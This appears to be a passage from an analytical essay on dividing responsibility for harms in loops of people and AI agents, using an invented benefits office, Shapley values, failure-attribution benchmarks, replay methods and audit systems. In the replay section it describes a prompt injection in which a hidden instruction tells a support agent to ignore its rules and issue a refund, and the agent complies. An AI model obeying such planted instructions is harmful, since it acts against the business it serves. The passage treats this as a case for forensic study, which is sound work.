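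The same ambiguity arises when we ask what would have happened if wrongful refusals in the invented office had risen by only one point. If the caseworker had kept the rise to one point by ignoring the agent, the agent would still have learned from that rise, and its wrongful recommendations would have risen by 0.9 points. If the technician had done so by freezing the agent's examples, its wrongful recommendations would not have risen at all. If another office used the same agent, this difference would matter a great deal to its claimants.

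### Dividing the 3.57 points

2.57 of the 3.57 points of harm would disappear if either the caseworker or the agent stopped responding to the other. Each of them is therefore responsible for all 2.57 under the but-for test, so their responsibility adds up to 5.14 points for 2.57 points of harm. The manager is responsible for the full 3.57, since none of the harm would have happened without the request.

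The Shapley value avoids counting the same harm twice. It divides a joint result by averaging what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. In the office, a party joins when it starts behaving as it really did. Before joining, the caseworker ignores the agent, and the agent learns nothing from the caseworker. The first to join adds nothing because the loop is still open, and the second adds 2.57 points by closing it. Each is second in half of the orders, so each gets 1.29 points.

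This treats the manager's request as given. If the manager counts as a party too, there are six possible orders. The manager joins first or second in four of them, adding 1 point, and last in the other two, adding all 3.57 points because a loop with no request has nothing to amplify. The manager's share is the average, 1.86. The caseworker adds 2.57 points when joining last, which happens in two of the six orders, and nothing otherwise, so the caseworker's share is 0.86, as is the agent's.

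The technician could reasonably count as well, since the loop would not have existed if nobody had connected it. The 2.57 points then depend on four parties, so each party's share of them falls to 0.64. The manager still has the original point in addition. One could also leave the agent out, treating it as equipment that responds as it was built to, which would raise the caseworker's share again.

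| How the harm is divided | Manager | Caseworker | Agent | Technician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 3.57 | 2.57 | 2.57 | not counted |
| Shapley, with the request taken as given | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.29 | not counted |
| Shapley, three parties | 1.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | not counted |
| Shapley, four parties | 1.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Shapley, manager and caseworker only | 2.29 | 1.29 | not counted | not counted |

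The caseworker behaves the same way in every row. The Shapley shares add up to 3.57 each time, apart from rounding, so the arithmetic is no basis for choosing between the rows. An organisation could exploit this. If connecting the loop had required two technicians, there would be five parties and the caseworker's share would fall to 0.51.

The shares also depend on the baseline, meaning what each party would otherwise have done. If the office bought the agent for its staff to use, it is unrealistic to compare the caseworker with someone who ignores it completely. Suppose a reasonable caseworker would have followed the agent half as closely, adopting 0.4 of any rise in its recommendations instead of 0.8. The extra refusals would then have settled at 1.56 points, so by the but-for test the caseworker is responsible for 2.01 points instead of 2.57. People can disagree about what a reasonable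 caseworker would have done, and they can't resolve that disagreement by calculation.

### Blame over a sequence of decisions

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) study groups whose earlier decisions affect their later ones. They measure harm against the best result the group could have achieved together. They confirm that if each member is blamed for what they could have improved alone, the total blame can exceed the harm, as in the office example. They also prove that the Shapley value is the only method that distributes exactly the total harm, treats equal contributors equally, and never gives a member less blame for contributing more.

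However, the Shapley value can increase a person's blame when they do better. In an invented case that fits their definitions, a caseworker sends doubtful claims to an auditor who barely reads them, and 10 in every 100 claimants are wrongly refused. A careful auditor would reduce this to 2. The caseworker then starts deciding the claims alone by a rough rule, which lowers the figure to 9, the best the caseworker can do with this auditor. Under the Shapley value, the caseworker's blame rises from 0.5 points to 3.5, while the auditor's falls from 7.5 to 3.5.

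There is some logic to this. While the caseworker was sending claims on, the office needed little more than a better auditor to get down to 2. Now both people would have to change. But the caseworker has spared one claimant in every hundred and gets seven times as much blame as before, which is a bad incentive. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that never punishes improvement in this way, though it leaves some of the harm unassigned. They also hold that nobody should get more blame merely because the records of what people did are incomplete.

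Their method concerns average performance over time, but a claimant wants to know about one refusal. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), by the same three researchers, deals with particular events and links sequences of decisions to structural causal models.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, combine a version of the NESS test with the Shapley value to assign responsibility when outcomes involve chance. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The chance of a crash would still have been 0.12 if both had braked, and Mu and Najib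 hold neither car responsible for that part. They divide the remaining 0.88 between the cars, giving 0.64 to the first and 0.24 to the second. The first car's share is larger because it had a better chance of preventing the crash by braking.

This is a sensible way to treat the office's unavoidable mistakes, since even a very good process would get some unclear claims wrong. But Mu and Najib assume that each party chooses based only on the current situation. Their model can represent a caseworker whose standards have shifted over months only if it includes those standards as part of the situation.

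### Comparing the loop with a person working alone

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) presents a framework designed for people working with AI. It defines an action's blameworthiness as how much the action raises the probability of harm compared with a reference action, or zero if it does not raise it. The reference action is usually leaving every decision to a human. The framework also reduces the blame if the action saves money or effort. That seems wrong for the benefits office, where the savings would go to the office and the harm to claimants.

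One way to assign responsibility for a particular mistake is to ask whether a human working alone would have made the same one, and whether the AI flagged the case, meaning that it asked a human to decide. A mistake is inevitable if the human would have made it alone, and avoidable otherwise. Under this approach, the human is responsible for inevitable mistakes in flagged cases. The AI and whoever designed the flagging are responsible for all the others, including inevitable mistakes in cases the AI did not flag.

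In a test of this method on chest X-rays, a weak image-recognition model diagnosed pneumonia and passed uncertain cases to a stronger model, which stood in for the doctor. Together they made 73 avoidable mistakes and 85 inevitable ones, and the weak model had passed on only 2 of the 85. The "doctor" was therefore responsible for 2 of the 158 mistakes. No actual doctor took part, so the numbers illustrate the method and are not evidence about hospitals.

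The framework applies only to models without cycles, and Qi and colleagues leave sequences of decisions to future research. In a loop, the first problem would be the reference action. Glickman and Sharot found that people who worked with a biased model came to share its bias in their own first answers. If the invented office removed the agent today, the caseworker, deciding the same claims alone, might well refuse many of the same people. The framework would classify those refusals as inevitable, although the loop had produced them. A better reference would be how the caseworker decided claims before the agent arrived, or how a colleague who had never used it would decide them.

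With a sound reference, probabilities can help a single claimant. The loop raised the chance of a wrongful refusal by 2.57 percentage points, and the request and the loop together raised it by 3.57. Suppose the office was already wrongly refusing 2 in every 100 people entitled to the money, and now refuses 5.57. A wrongly refused claimant can be 64 per cent confident that the request and the loop together made the difference, but only 46 per cent confident that the loop did. If a court required the cause to be more probable than not, the claimant could win against the manager and lose against the technician, even though the loop added more refusals than the request did by itself.

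### From a causal share to a moral one

With three parties, the caseworker's 0.86 points are 24 per cent of the harm, but this does not mean that the caseworker deserves 24 per cent of the blame. The caseworker and the agent get equal shares because the loop needed both equally, but of the two, only the caseworker can deserve blame. Moving the agent's share to the caseworker would punish a person for working with a machine. Moving it to the technician or the supplier could be fair, but only if they were at fault in how they set up the agent.

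Deciding whom to count is already partly a moral judgement. A claimant who lost a payslip is a but-for cause of the refusal, since the caseworker would have granted the claim if it had included the payslip. Nobody would give the claimant a share of responsibility, because the claimant was entitled to the money anyway. Ye makes a similar point about records of who contributed what to a piece of work. Such records are evidence, but they cannot show whether a contribution was legitimate or who should answer for the harm.

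A person may also be responsible for something they did not cause. Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, imagines two workers in separate rooms of a chemical plant. There will be an explosion unless both press a button at the same moment. They cannot contact each other, and each decides to keep reading a magazine. Sartorio thinks both workers are clearly responsible for the explosion, since otherwise each worker's bad behaviour would excuse the other.

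Suppose that nobody is in the second room and that a machine is meant to press the button there, but the button sticks. Sartorio argues that the first worker's failure to press the other button did not cause the explosion, because pressing one button would not have prevented it. If that failure were a cause, then so would be failing to jump in after a drowning child when sharks would have stopped the rescue, and eventually almost any omission would be a cause of whatever followed it. But whether a person or a machine was in the second room cannot affect what the first worker caused. So the first worker did not cause the explosion in the original case either, but is still responsible for it.

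Sartorio's solution is that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they are responsible for something that caused it, and that cause need not be their own act. The workers' joint failure to press both buttons caused the explosion, and each of them is responsible for that failure.

People who accept the NESS test will not be persuaded, because one unpressed button was enough for the explosion, so each failure to press was a cause. Braham and van Hees would also hold the worker responsible when the other button was stuck, since the worker did not know this and could have pressed their own. Sartorio would say this worker is responsible only for not trying. Sartorio's reasoning also counts against Qi and colleagues' treatment of the 83 inevitable mistakes that the model did not flag. If the doctor would have innocently made the same mistake, the designer is responsible for a system that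 failed to ask for help, but not for the wrong diagnosis.

The disagreement matters in a mixed loop because the other party is a machine. Suppose the invented office reopened a refused claim only if both the caseworker and the agent marked it as doubtful, and neither did. If a second caseworker had been doing the agent's job, Sartorio would hold both caseworkers responsible for the refusal that stood. If the agent is more like a stuck button, the caseworker is responsible only for failing to mark the claim, and the same conduct is less serious because software has replaced a colleague. But Sartorio's button stuck through a purely mechanical fault, whereas the agent did not mark the claim because it had learned from refusals that the caseworker made and the technician let through unchecked. To the extent that those people were at fault, the case is closer to the one with two caseworkers, and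 the caseworker shares responsibility for the refusal with the technician.

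## What logs and replays can show

The calculations for the invented benefits office relied on assumptions about what each party did and what would have happened if one of them had acted differently. A real investigator needs evidence for both. For AI agents, much of that evidence already exists, because software can log everything an agent reads and does. Researchers have built tools that search these logs for the cause of a failure, mainly to help developers fix their systems. These tools might also help establish responsibility, at least for the agent's part in a mixed loop.

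### Finding the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the name automated failure attribution to the task of finding the decisive error in the log of a failed run, and the AI agent that made it. A decisive error is a step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, they choose the earliest.

The Who&When benchmark has 184 failed runs, which three experts labelled by hand. This took them about 84 hours, and at first they were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. In the main results from 2025, language models had 53.5 per cent accuracy in naming the agent responsible for a failure, but only 14.2 per cent in naming the step. Scores depended heavily on the length of the run. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the original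 step scores were 25.5 per cent on the half of the benchmark with short runs and 8.8 per cent on the half with long runs.

The best scores had risen a lot by late 2026. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model map which steps depend on which, then estimate how correcting each suspect step would change the result. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace how errors spread between steps and how agents get stuck repeating themselves. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompt commercial models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

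| | Correct steps, short runs (%) | Correct steps, long runs (%) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1 | 4.2 | Reported by Liao and colleagues |
| Wang and colleagues | 53.2 | 24.1 | Given the task's correct answer; best of six models in each column |
| Zheng and colleagues | 52.4 | 39.3 | Prompting alone; best model in each column |
| Liao and colleagues | 50.0 | 32.8 | No correct answer; GPT-4o, average of three attempts |

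The last two rows are more realistic, because an investigator often doesn't have the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues' scores on long runs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that they tested only 28 such runs. If so, a single run changes a score by nearly 4 points. Scores may keep rising, because Zheng and colleagues also found that models' internal activity contains more information about the faulty step than their answers do. One small model named the right step in at most 14 per cent of short runs, but a simple classifier using its internal activity found the step in 48 per cent.

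A more complete log also helps. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs, including everything the agents had read as well as what they wrote. Step accuracy was 30 per cent with the full log and 17 per cent without the inputs and the description of the system. Letting the investigating model rerun parts of the system raised it to 33 per cent. In the benefits office, a log of the agent's recommendations would be of little use without the past decisions that the agent consulted.

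Some of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Suppose the agent wrongly recommends refusing a claim and the caseworker, whose job is to check the recommendation, approves the refusal. Correcting either step would have prevented the wrong refusal, so Zhang and colleagues' rule attributes the failure to the agent's recommendation because it came first. Chen and colleagues don't consider a mistake decisive if someone later has the job of catching it, so their rule attributes the failure to the caseworker's approval. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run can have several valid attributions and recommends reporting all the plausible ones, with reasons. This approach seems more suitable when people's reputations are at stake.

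### Planted errors and natural ones

The highest scores come from runs that researchers made fail on purpose. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a system that found the right step in 90.9 per cent of failures in the Who&When Pro benchmark. On Chen and colleagues' natural failures, the same method found it in 27.1 per cent. Length explains some of the difference, since the natural runs average 27 candidate steps and the Who&When Pro runs about 6.

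The way the benchmark was made probably matters too. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators took successful runs, injected one error into each, and kept the 12,326 cases in which the error turned success into failure, so they know where each error is. But Xu and Gao (2026) show in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that the injection can leave traces. In one of the agent systems, the agent's written reasoning almost always stops after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7 per cent of the time. Models trained on these labels scored almost perfectly, then lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

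In another benchmark, a classifier that saw only the words of one step at a time scored 66 per cent on injected errors, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4.1. On natural failures it scored 20 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for GPT-4.1. A wrongful refusal in a real office would be a natural failure, so an office that bought such a tool should expect a result much closer to 27 per cent than to 91.

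### Replaying a run with one thing changed

Even a careful reader of a log can mistake something that accompanied a failure for its cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading alone cannot distinguish the two. The alternative is a replay, which means running the recorded process again from a chosen step with one change.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. To find the step that caused the refund, Shah's method works as follows:

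1. Restore what the agent had in front of it at one step, keeping all earlier steps as they were.
2. Have the same model make that decision again. Language models choose partly at random, so it may decide differently.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, and repeat this many times.
4. Compare how often the outcome is bad with what happened in the original run, allowing for chance.
5. Do the same for every step, and take the latest one at which a new choice still rescues the run.

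The last rule is needed because redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it. If the agent looks up the order again, it may then decide against the refund, which makes the lookup seem important when only the decision mattered. Redrawing the confirmation can't save the run, because the refund has already gone out. Shah therefore chooses the latest step that could still save the run, whereas Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. When either of two corrections would have been enough, responsibility can fall on different agents under the two rules.

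Testing one step at a time is unreliable when a failure requires two mistakes together. Suppose the agent in the invented office wrongly recommends refusal only if it both misreads a payslip and skips a check of the earnings database. It made both mistakes in the actual run, but in repeated runs it would make each one 30 per cent of the time.

Redrawing the payslip step alone, with the check still skipped, lowers the chance of a wrong recommendation from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. Redrawing the check alone also has an effect of 0.7. Redrawing both steps lowers the chance to 0.09, a total effect of 0.91, so adding the two separate effects to get 1.4 counts part of the total twice. If we instead measure each step's effect after redrawing the other, each step lowers the chance only from 0.3 to 0.09. These two effects of 0.21 add up to 0.42, less than half of the total. If the agent hardly ever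 repeated its mistakes, each step would have an effect of nearly 1 under the first method and nearly 0 under the second.

The Shapley value averages the two results, which gives each step 0.455. Shah tested this on an artificial process with the same total effect of 0.91, in which two steps had to fail together and a third was irrelevant. The method estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the third. This confirms that the calculation works when the right answer is known, but provides little evidence of how well it works on real agents.

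Redrawing could also miss the drift at the benefits office, because it detects only decisions that might have gone differently by chance. If the agent has learned from its examples to refuse every claim with a missing payslip, it will refuse on every redraw, and no step will stand out. Shah's software also lets an investigator edit what the agent had read, so the investigator could replace the recent examples with ones from before the manager's request. If the recommendation then changed, that would be good evidence that the drift had affected this claim.

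*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to test whether a diagnosis works. A language model reads a failed run from a simulated retailer's back office and proposes a replacement for one action. The researchers restore the situation before that step, substitute the new action and let the original agent continue. Because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try anyway, they also run a placebo that keeps the agent's original action. On 62 failures that a rerun was unlikely to fix by luck, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, though its lead over the other models could be chance. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

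Repairing a failure does not necessarily reveal its cause, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. A late action can make up for an early mistake. Similarly, an auditor might have been able to save a claim that they had no part in refusing.

### Why a mixed loop resists replay

Replay depends on restoring the original situation. Canale and Soulis can check that every recorded observation is reproduced exactly, because their retailer is a simulation. Shah notes that commercial language models do not reproduce their answers exactly, even on settings meant to remove randomness, so he reports how often the replayed actions match. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) addresses which reconstructed situations are good enough to analyse in the first place.

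Investigators cannot restore a person to an earlier state in this way. If an investigator asks the caseworker in June to decide January's claims again, the answers will reflect June's habits, and the caseworker may remember some of the files. A colleague who has never used the agent could decide the claims instead, but is a different person. An investigator could rerun a computer model of the caseworker as often as necessary, but its behaviour would depend on the investigator's assumptions about how much the agent's recommendations had influenced the caseworker.

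Real actions also have consequences outside the log. Shah excludes tools with real side effects and uses imitations instead. In the office, a refused claimant may have borrowed money, moved in with relatives or given up applying. An investigator can imagine what that person would have done if the claim had been paid, but can't find out by replaying the agent.

Searching for the earliest decisive error assumes that the loop has a beginning. The log of one claim begins when the agent opens the file, and by then the agent's examples already contain months of drift. Going back further only turns up earlier refusals that the agent had also influenced. Even the manager's request, a seemingly natural place to stop, was a response to overpayments that came from still earlier decisions.

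There may also be no decisive error. If the agent learned from a hundred doubtful refusals, correcting any one of them would hardly change its next recommendation. Wang and colleagues allow for failures that no single correction would fix, and choose the step whose correction helps most. With a hundred nearly equal refusals, that method would single out one caseworker's decision because correcting it helps very slightly more than correcting the others.

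### What actions alone cannot reveal

An investigator cannot rerun the caseworker to test for bias. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that detecting bias from the caseworker's past decisions can also be impossible, however long the record is.

In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with an unknown chance of success, and learns from what seems to happen. A user with a fixed bias misperceives some results, always at the same rates. Let *u* be the chance of seeing a success as a success, and *v* the chance of seeing a failure as a success. An option that really succeeds with probability *μ* then seems to succeed with probability

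*ν* = *uμ* + *v*(1 − *μ*)

Suppose that two tools work 20 and 60 per cent of the time, and that the user recognises every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes. To this user, the tools seem to work 60 and 80 per cent of the time. An unbiased user whose tools work 60 and 80 per cent of the time would see the same pattern of results. If both users start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, any sequence of beliefs and choices is equally likely for both. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess which user is biased. In simulations, standard classifiers were right 50 per cent of the time.

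The result depends on the observer not seeing whether the choices succeeded. It applies only loosely to the benefits office, because a caseworker seldom learns whether a refusal was right, but the same difficulty arises there. A caseworker who refuses unusually many claims may be too strict or may receive weaker claims, and an observer cannot tell which from a list of refusals.

Confirmation bias depends on what the user already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the more confident the user is in an option, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. Such a user can get stuck on an inferior option forever. This makes the bias detectable. If an observer makes the user's favourite option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will give up on it, while a biased one will keep choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to separate the two kinds of user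 clearly. A version that let users choose freely and only then made the option fail took 27 rounds but imposed fewer failures on unbiased users.

The two results concern different biases. Nobody has proved whether passive observation could reveal confirmation bias. The test with forced failures does not work for every fixed bias, because someone who overlooks some successes but always recognises failures would react to the forced failures just as an unbiased person with worse options would. All the users were simulated, and real people also have moods, habits and changing goals. Biechy and colleagues think that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, and that nobody should fabricate outcomes.

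The office should not invent appeal results to see how the caseworker reacts. With the staff's consent, it could mix some claims that an auditor has already decided into the normal queue. Unlike the observer in the theorem, the office would then know the right answers. The test could show that the caseworker is too strict, but not how much of that strictness came from the agent.

### Signed records and certified audits

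*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that organisations record provenance, meaning where each influence on an outcome came from, throughout an agent's life. The records would measure each party's contribution, let others trace it, and be available while the agent is running, so that someone can intervene before harm becomes irreversible.

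One proposal defines a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if the party's decisions had been removed or neutralised. The party's responsibility is proportional to this contribution if a reasonably informed person in its role should have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any responsibility left unassigned goes to institutions that could have closed this gap but did not, so the shares add up to one by definition. The records cannot determine what a technician should have foreseen.

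*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a working system for groups of agents and machines. Every participant signs each message and lists the earlier messages it acted on, and the system seals the messages so that others can detect later changes. After a harm, the system discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It grades the rest by Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility and checks each supposed cause by replay. Its report covers four elements from the law of negligence: whether a party had a duty, whether the party breached that duty, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm resulted.

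When Du and Chen's system assigned degrees of responsibility to language models solving maths problems in groups, its average error was 0.16, compared with 0.59 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. The correct degrees came from the same theory of responsibility that the system uses, so this result shows that the system applies the theory well, not that the theory is right. A test on 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault is more persuasive. The system assigned no blame in any of them, while the language models used for comparison named someone every time, even though "none" was an allowed answer.

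Du and Chen prove that their system never finds a party culpable if that party followed all its registered duties. A malicious insider can still make an innocent party a cause of the harm, but the system will not report that party as culpable. The same protection means the system can miss someone who follows every rule but makes an honest mistake that harms somebody. Du and Chen prove that, wherever such mistakes are possible, no standard based only on the record can both clear everyone who followed their duties and catch everyone whose wrong answer caused harm.

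When Du and Chen changed the registered duties but not the causal facts, findings of culpability reversed in about 70 per cent of cases. The system will clear the caseworker of blame for the drift if their only duty is to read the file and the recommendation before deciding, but it may not if they must also report unusual patterns of refusal.

A system like this would improve the office's records by listing the past decisions the agent relied on for each recommendation, so an auditor could follow the agent's half of the loop. But Du and Chen assume that all influence between participants passes through the recorded messages, which isn't true of the caseworker's half. The caseworker may have absorbed the agent's bias without realising it, as Glickman and Sharot's experiments suggest, and might honestly leave the agent's recommendations out of the reasons for a refusal. The system also handles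 only harms that occur at a definite moment, so it could examine one refusal but not a gradual rise in refusals.

### What a record leaves open

Records can also change how people behave. Ye describes interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists often used AI to draft, summarise and translate but were reluctant to tell colleagues, who might think them lazy. If people can lose credit because of what a log shows, they have a reason to work outside it. The caseworker might paste a difficult file into a private chatbot, and the office's record would omit one of the influences most important to capture.

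Even a complete record would not show whether an influence was legitimate. A manager may ask for stricter checks because staff have been paying claims without reading them, or to save money by wearing claimants down. The message to the caseworker and the refusals that follow could be identical in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs to know the manager's reasons and what the office's rules permit.

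A record also can't establish who must answer to the claimant. A signature identifies who made a decision, but that person can answer for it only if someone has given them the duty to explain it and the authority to correct it. Wang and colleagues warn against using their method to judge accountability automatically, and want it to assist people who analyse failures. The caseworker signs every refusal and the technician signs none, so an office that assigns blame from the log alone will tend to blame the caseworker.

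## A proof that individual accountability can fail in loops

Even perfect records would not help if there were no acceptable way to divide responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue in their Accountability Incompleteness Theorem that once the agents in a loop of people and AI are autonomous enough, no division of responsibility among the individual participants can meet four plausible conditions. Their theorem is about how well each participant can predict the outcome, whereas Braham and van Hees's was about how a group shares power.

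### The four axioms

For each type of outcome, such as a wrongful refusal, an institution gives every participant *i* a share of responsibility, ρᵢ. Participants can be people or AI agents. The shares must satisfy four axioms:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Only participants who causally affected the outcome get a share | ρᵢ > 0 only if CEᵢ > 0 |
| Foreseeability bound | Nobody's share exceeds their ability to foresee the outcome | ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ |
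| Non-vacuity | At least one participant has a share of some minimum size | ρᵢ ≥ τ for some *i* |
| Completeness | The shares account for all of the responsibility | Σρᵢ = 1 |

CEᵢ is how much *i*'s action changes the probability of the outcome, compared with a reference action. κᵢ is the probability of the outcome given what *i* does and knows at the time. The institution chooses the minimum τ, which must be above zero but can be arbitrarily small.

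### Autonomy and the threshold

Tibebu and Shemtaga define four kinds of autonomy, but the theorem uses only two. Executive autonomy is the probability that an agent takes an action its human supervisor would not approve. An action counts as approved if the supervisor would choose it with probability above 1/(2|A|), where |A| is the number of available actions. If the only options are to grant or refuse a claim, the cut-off is one quarter.

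Epistemic autonomy measures how independent the agent's beliefs are of the supervisor's. It equals 1 − *I*/*H*, where *H* is the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs and *I* is how much knowing the supervisor's beliefs reduces that uncertainty. It is 0 if the supervisor's beliefs determine the agent's, and 1 if the two are statistically independent.

Multiplying the two gives an agent's compound autonomy. Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in a mixed loop, and |C_min| the number of participants in the smallest mixed loop. The theorem applies if there is such a loop and

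Λ > 1 − 1/|C_min|

The threshold is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 for a loop of two, such as the caseworker and the agent in the invented benefits office. It is 0.67 for a loop of three and 0.9 for a loop of ten.

### How the remainder arises

Suppose the office bought a more independent agent, with an executive autonomy of 0.8 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.75. Its compound autonomy would be 0.6, which is above the threshold. The proof then works as follows:

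1. Choose an outcome that only the participants in the loop can affect. By attributability, everybody else's share is zero.
2. Part of the agent's behaviour comes from its own policy and from beliefs that the others do not share. Tibebu and Shemtaga infer that nobody in the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, which here is 0.4.
3. By the foreseeability bound, the caseworker and the agent can each have a share of at most 0.4, or 0.8 in total.
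4. Completeness requires a total of 1, but the missing 0.2 cannot go to anyone.

In general, the remainder is 1 − |C_min|(1 − Λ). Non-vacuity plays no part in the contradiction.

The loop matters mainly in the second step. Before acting, the last participant in a one-way chain can see what the others have done, and so may foresee the outcome well. In a loop, even an agent that knows its own plans has to predict how the others will respond to them.

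Loops also amplify influence, but the proof does not use this. Tibebu and Shemtaga show separately that individual effects in a loop do not add up to the total effect. In a simple linear loop with gain *g*, they calculate the difference as *g*/(1 − *g*). For the office's gain of 0.72, this is 2.57, which is also how many points the loop added to the manager's one point. The threshold is the same however strongly a loop amplifies, as long as the loop eventually settles. The theorem does not cover loops with a gain of 1 or more.

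Below the threshold, all the responsibility can be assigned despite the limits on foresight. With a compound autonomy of 0.3, the caseworker and the agent could each bear up to 0.7, and Tibebu and Shemtaga would divide responsibility in proportion to each participant's foresight. Above the threshold, they argue, some responsibility is left unassigned, and no audit or oversight board can remove it. Making the agent's beliefs clearer to the caseworker could, but they count that as reducing the agent's autonomy.

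### The 3,000 synthetic groups

Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the theorem on 3,000 computer-generated groups, each with five people, five AI agents, random connections and random autonomy scores. No group below the threshold had a remainder, and every group above the threshold that contained a mixed loop had one. This was guaranteed because they calculated the remainder from a formula that is positive exactly when Λ is above the threshold. The exercise could have exposed a programming error, but it involved no real incidents and no measurements of what anyone could foresee. They say it shows only that their model is internally consistent.

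Their worked examples also use invented numbers. A hospital with a Λ of 0.175 and a trading firm with 0.621 are both below their threshold of 0.67. The trading firm has no remainder until Tibebu and Shemtaga raise its Λ to 0.70, which produces one of 10 per cent. In a further simulation with highly autonomous agents, 6.9 per cent of groups were above the threshold when τ was 0.01, but nobody knows the figure for real organisations.

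### Foresight is not just a probability

The second step of the proof has a gap. Its premises limit how much a participant's information improves their prediction, but some outcomes are easy to predict without that information. Suppose an agent's beliefs are independent of the caseworker's, and it refuses 90 per cent of the claims that the caseworker would certainly have granted. Λ is then 0.9, so by the proof the caseworker's foresight is at most 10 per cent. But a caseworker who knows the agent's record can be 90 per cent sure that it will refuse any one of these claims. The proof's bound omits the outcome's overall probability, which a related bound in the paper's appendix includes.

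Rare harms cause the opposite problem. If ten people all know that a claim has a 2 per cent chance of ending in a wrongful refusal, each can bear at most 2 per cent of the responsibility, and together at most 20 per cent. The other 80 per cent would go unassigned even if no computers were involved. So a full division of responsibility may not exist even below the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result by assuming, on the basis of the NESS test, that the participants' foresight adds up to at least 1. But Wright's *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021) treats NESS as a test of causation, separate from questions of responsibility and liability.

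Capping responsibility by foresight also rewards ignorance, because κ depends on what a person knew, not what they should have known. A technician who had never read about drift could bear less responsibility than one who had. The cap can also be too low, since a driver who knowingly takes a 1% risk of killing somebody can deserve far more than 1% of the blame for the death.

There is even less reason for foresight to limit answerability, because on Kiener's account the caseworker can owe the claimant an answer for a refusal that nobody could have foreseen.

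### Who can take a share

The first step of the proof excludes some people too easily. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that every mixed loop produces some outcome that outsiders cannot affect, because an outsider's action does not change how the participants respond to each other. But an outsider can still affect the outcome by changing what the participants respond to. In the invented office, the manager is outside the loop between the caseworker and the agent, but the whole rise in refusals began with the manager's request. People who set up a loop or give it instructions may therefore be able to bear some of the remainder.

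The theorem also rests on the lenient assumption that AI agents can bear shares of responsibility. The loop in the hospital example contains a doctor, a diagnostic model and a treatment model. If all three had equal foresight, the proportional rule would assign two thirds of the responsibility to the two models. If only people can deserve blame, then by the paper's own bound the doctor could bear at most 0.825 and the rest would go unassigned. On that stricter view, any loop with only one person would leave some responsibility unassigned whenever Λ was above zero.

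### Why larger loops pass more easily

The threshold rises with the size of the smallest loop, so the theorem allows more autonomy in larger loops. This seems backwards, since responsibility is usually harder to assign when more people are involved. The threshold rises because each new participant adds 1 − Λ to the total responsibility the group can bear, even if they understand nothing about the outcome.

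At a Λ of 0.6, the caseworker and the agent can together bear at most 0.8 of the responsibility, which leaves 0.2 unassigned. If the office sent every recommendation through a clerk who could alter it, the three participants could bear up to 1.2, and nothing would be left unassigned. An institution can limit this effect by requiring someone to bear a large minimum share, τ, because the threshold can never exceed 1 − τ. If τ is 0.25, the threshold stops rising at 0.75.

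An even easier way to get below the threshold is to add one completely obedient program to a mixed loop. Λ is the lowest compound autonomy in any mixed loop, so the program reduces Λ to zero, however independent the other agents are.

### People who change

Tibebu and Shemtaga treat each person's way of deciding as fixed within a "decision epoch", and argue that a less idealised model of people could only strengthen their result. But people change as they work with agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without their approval for each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions behind them.

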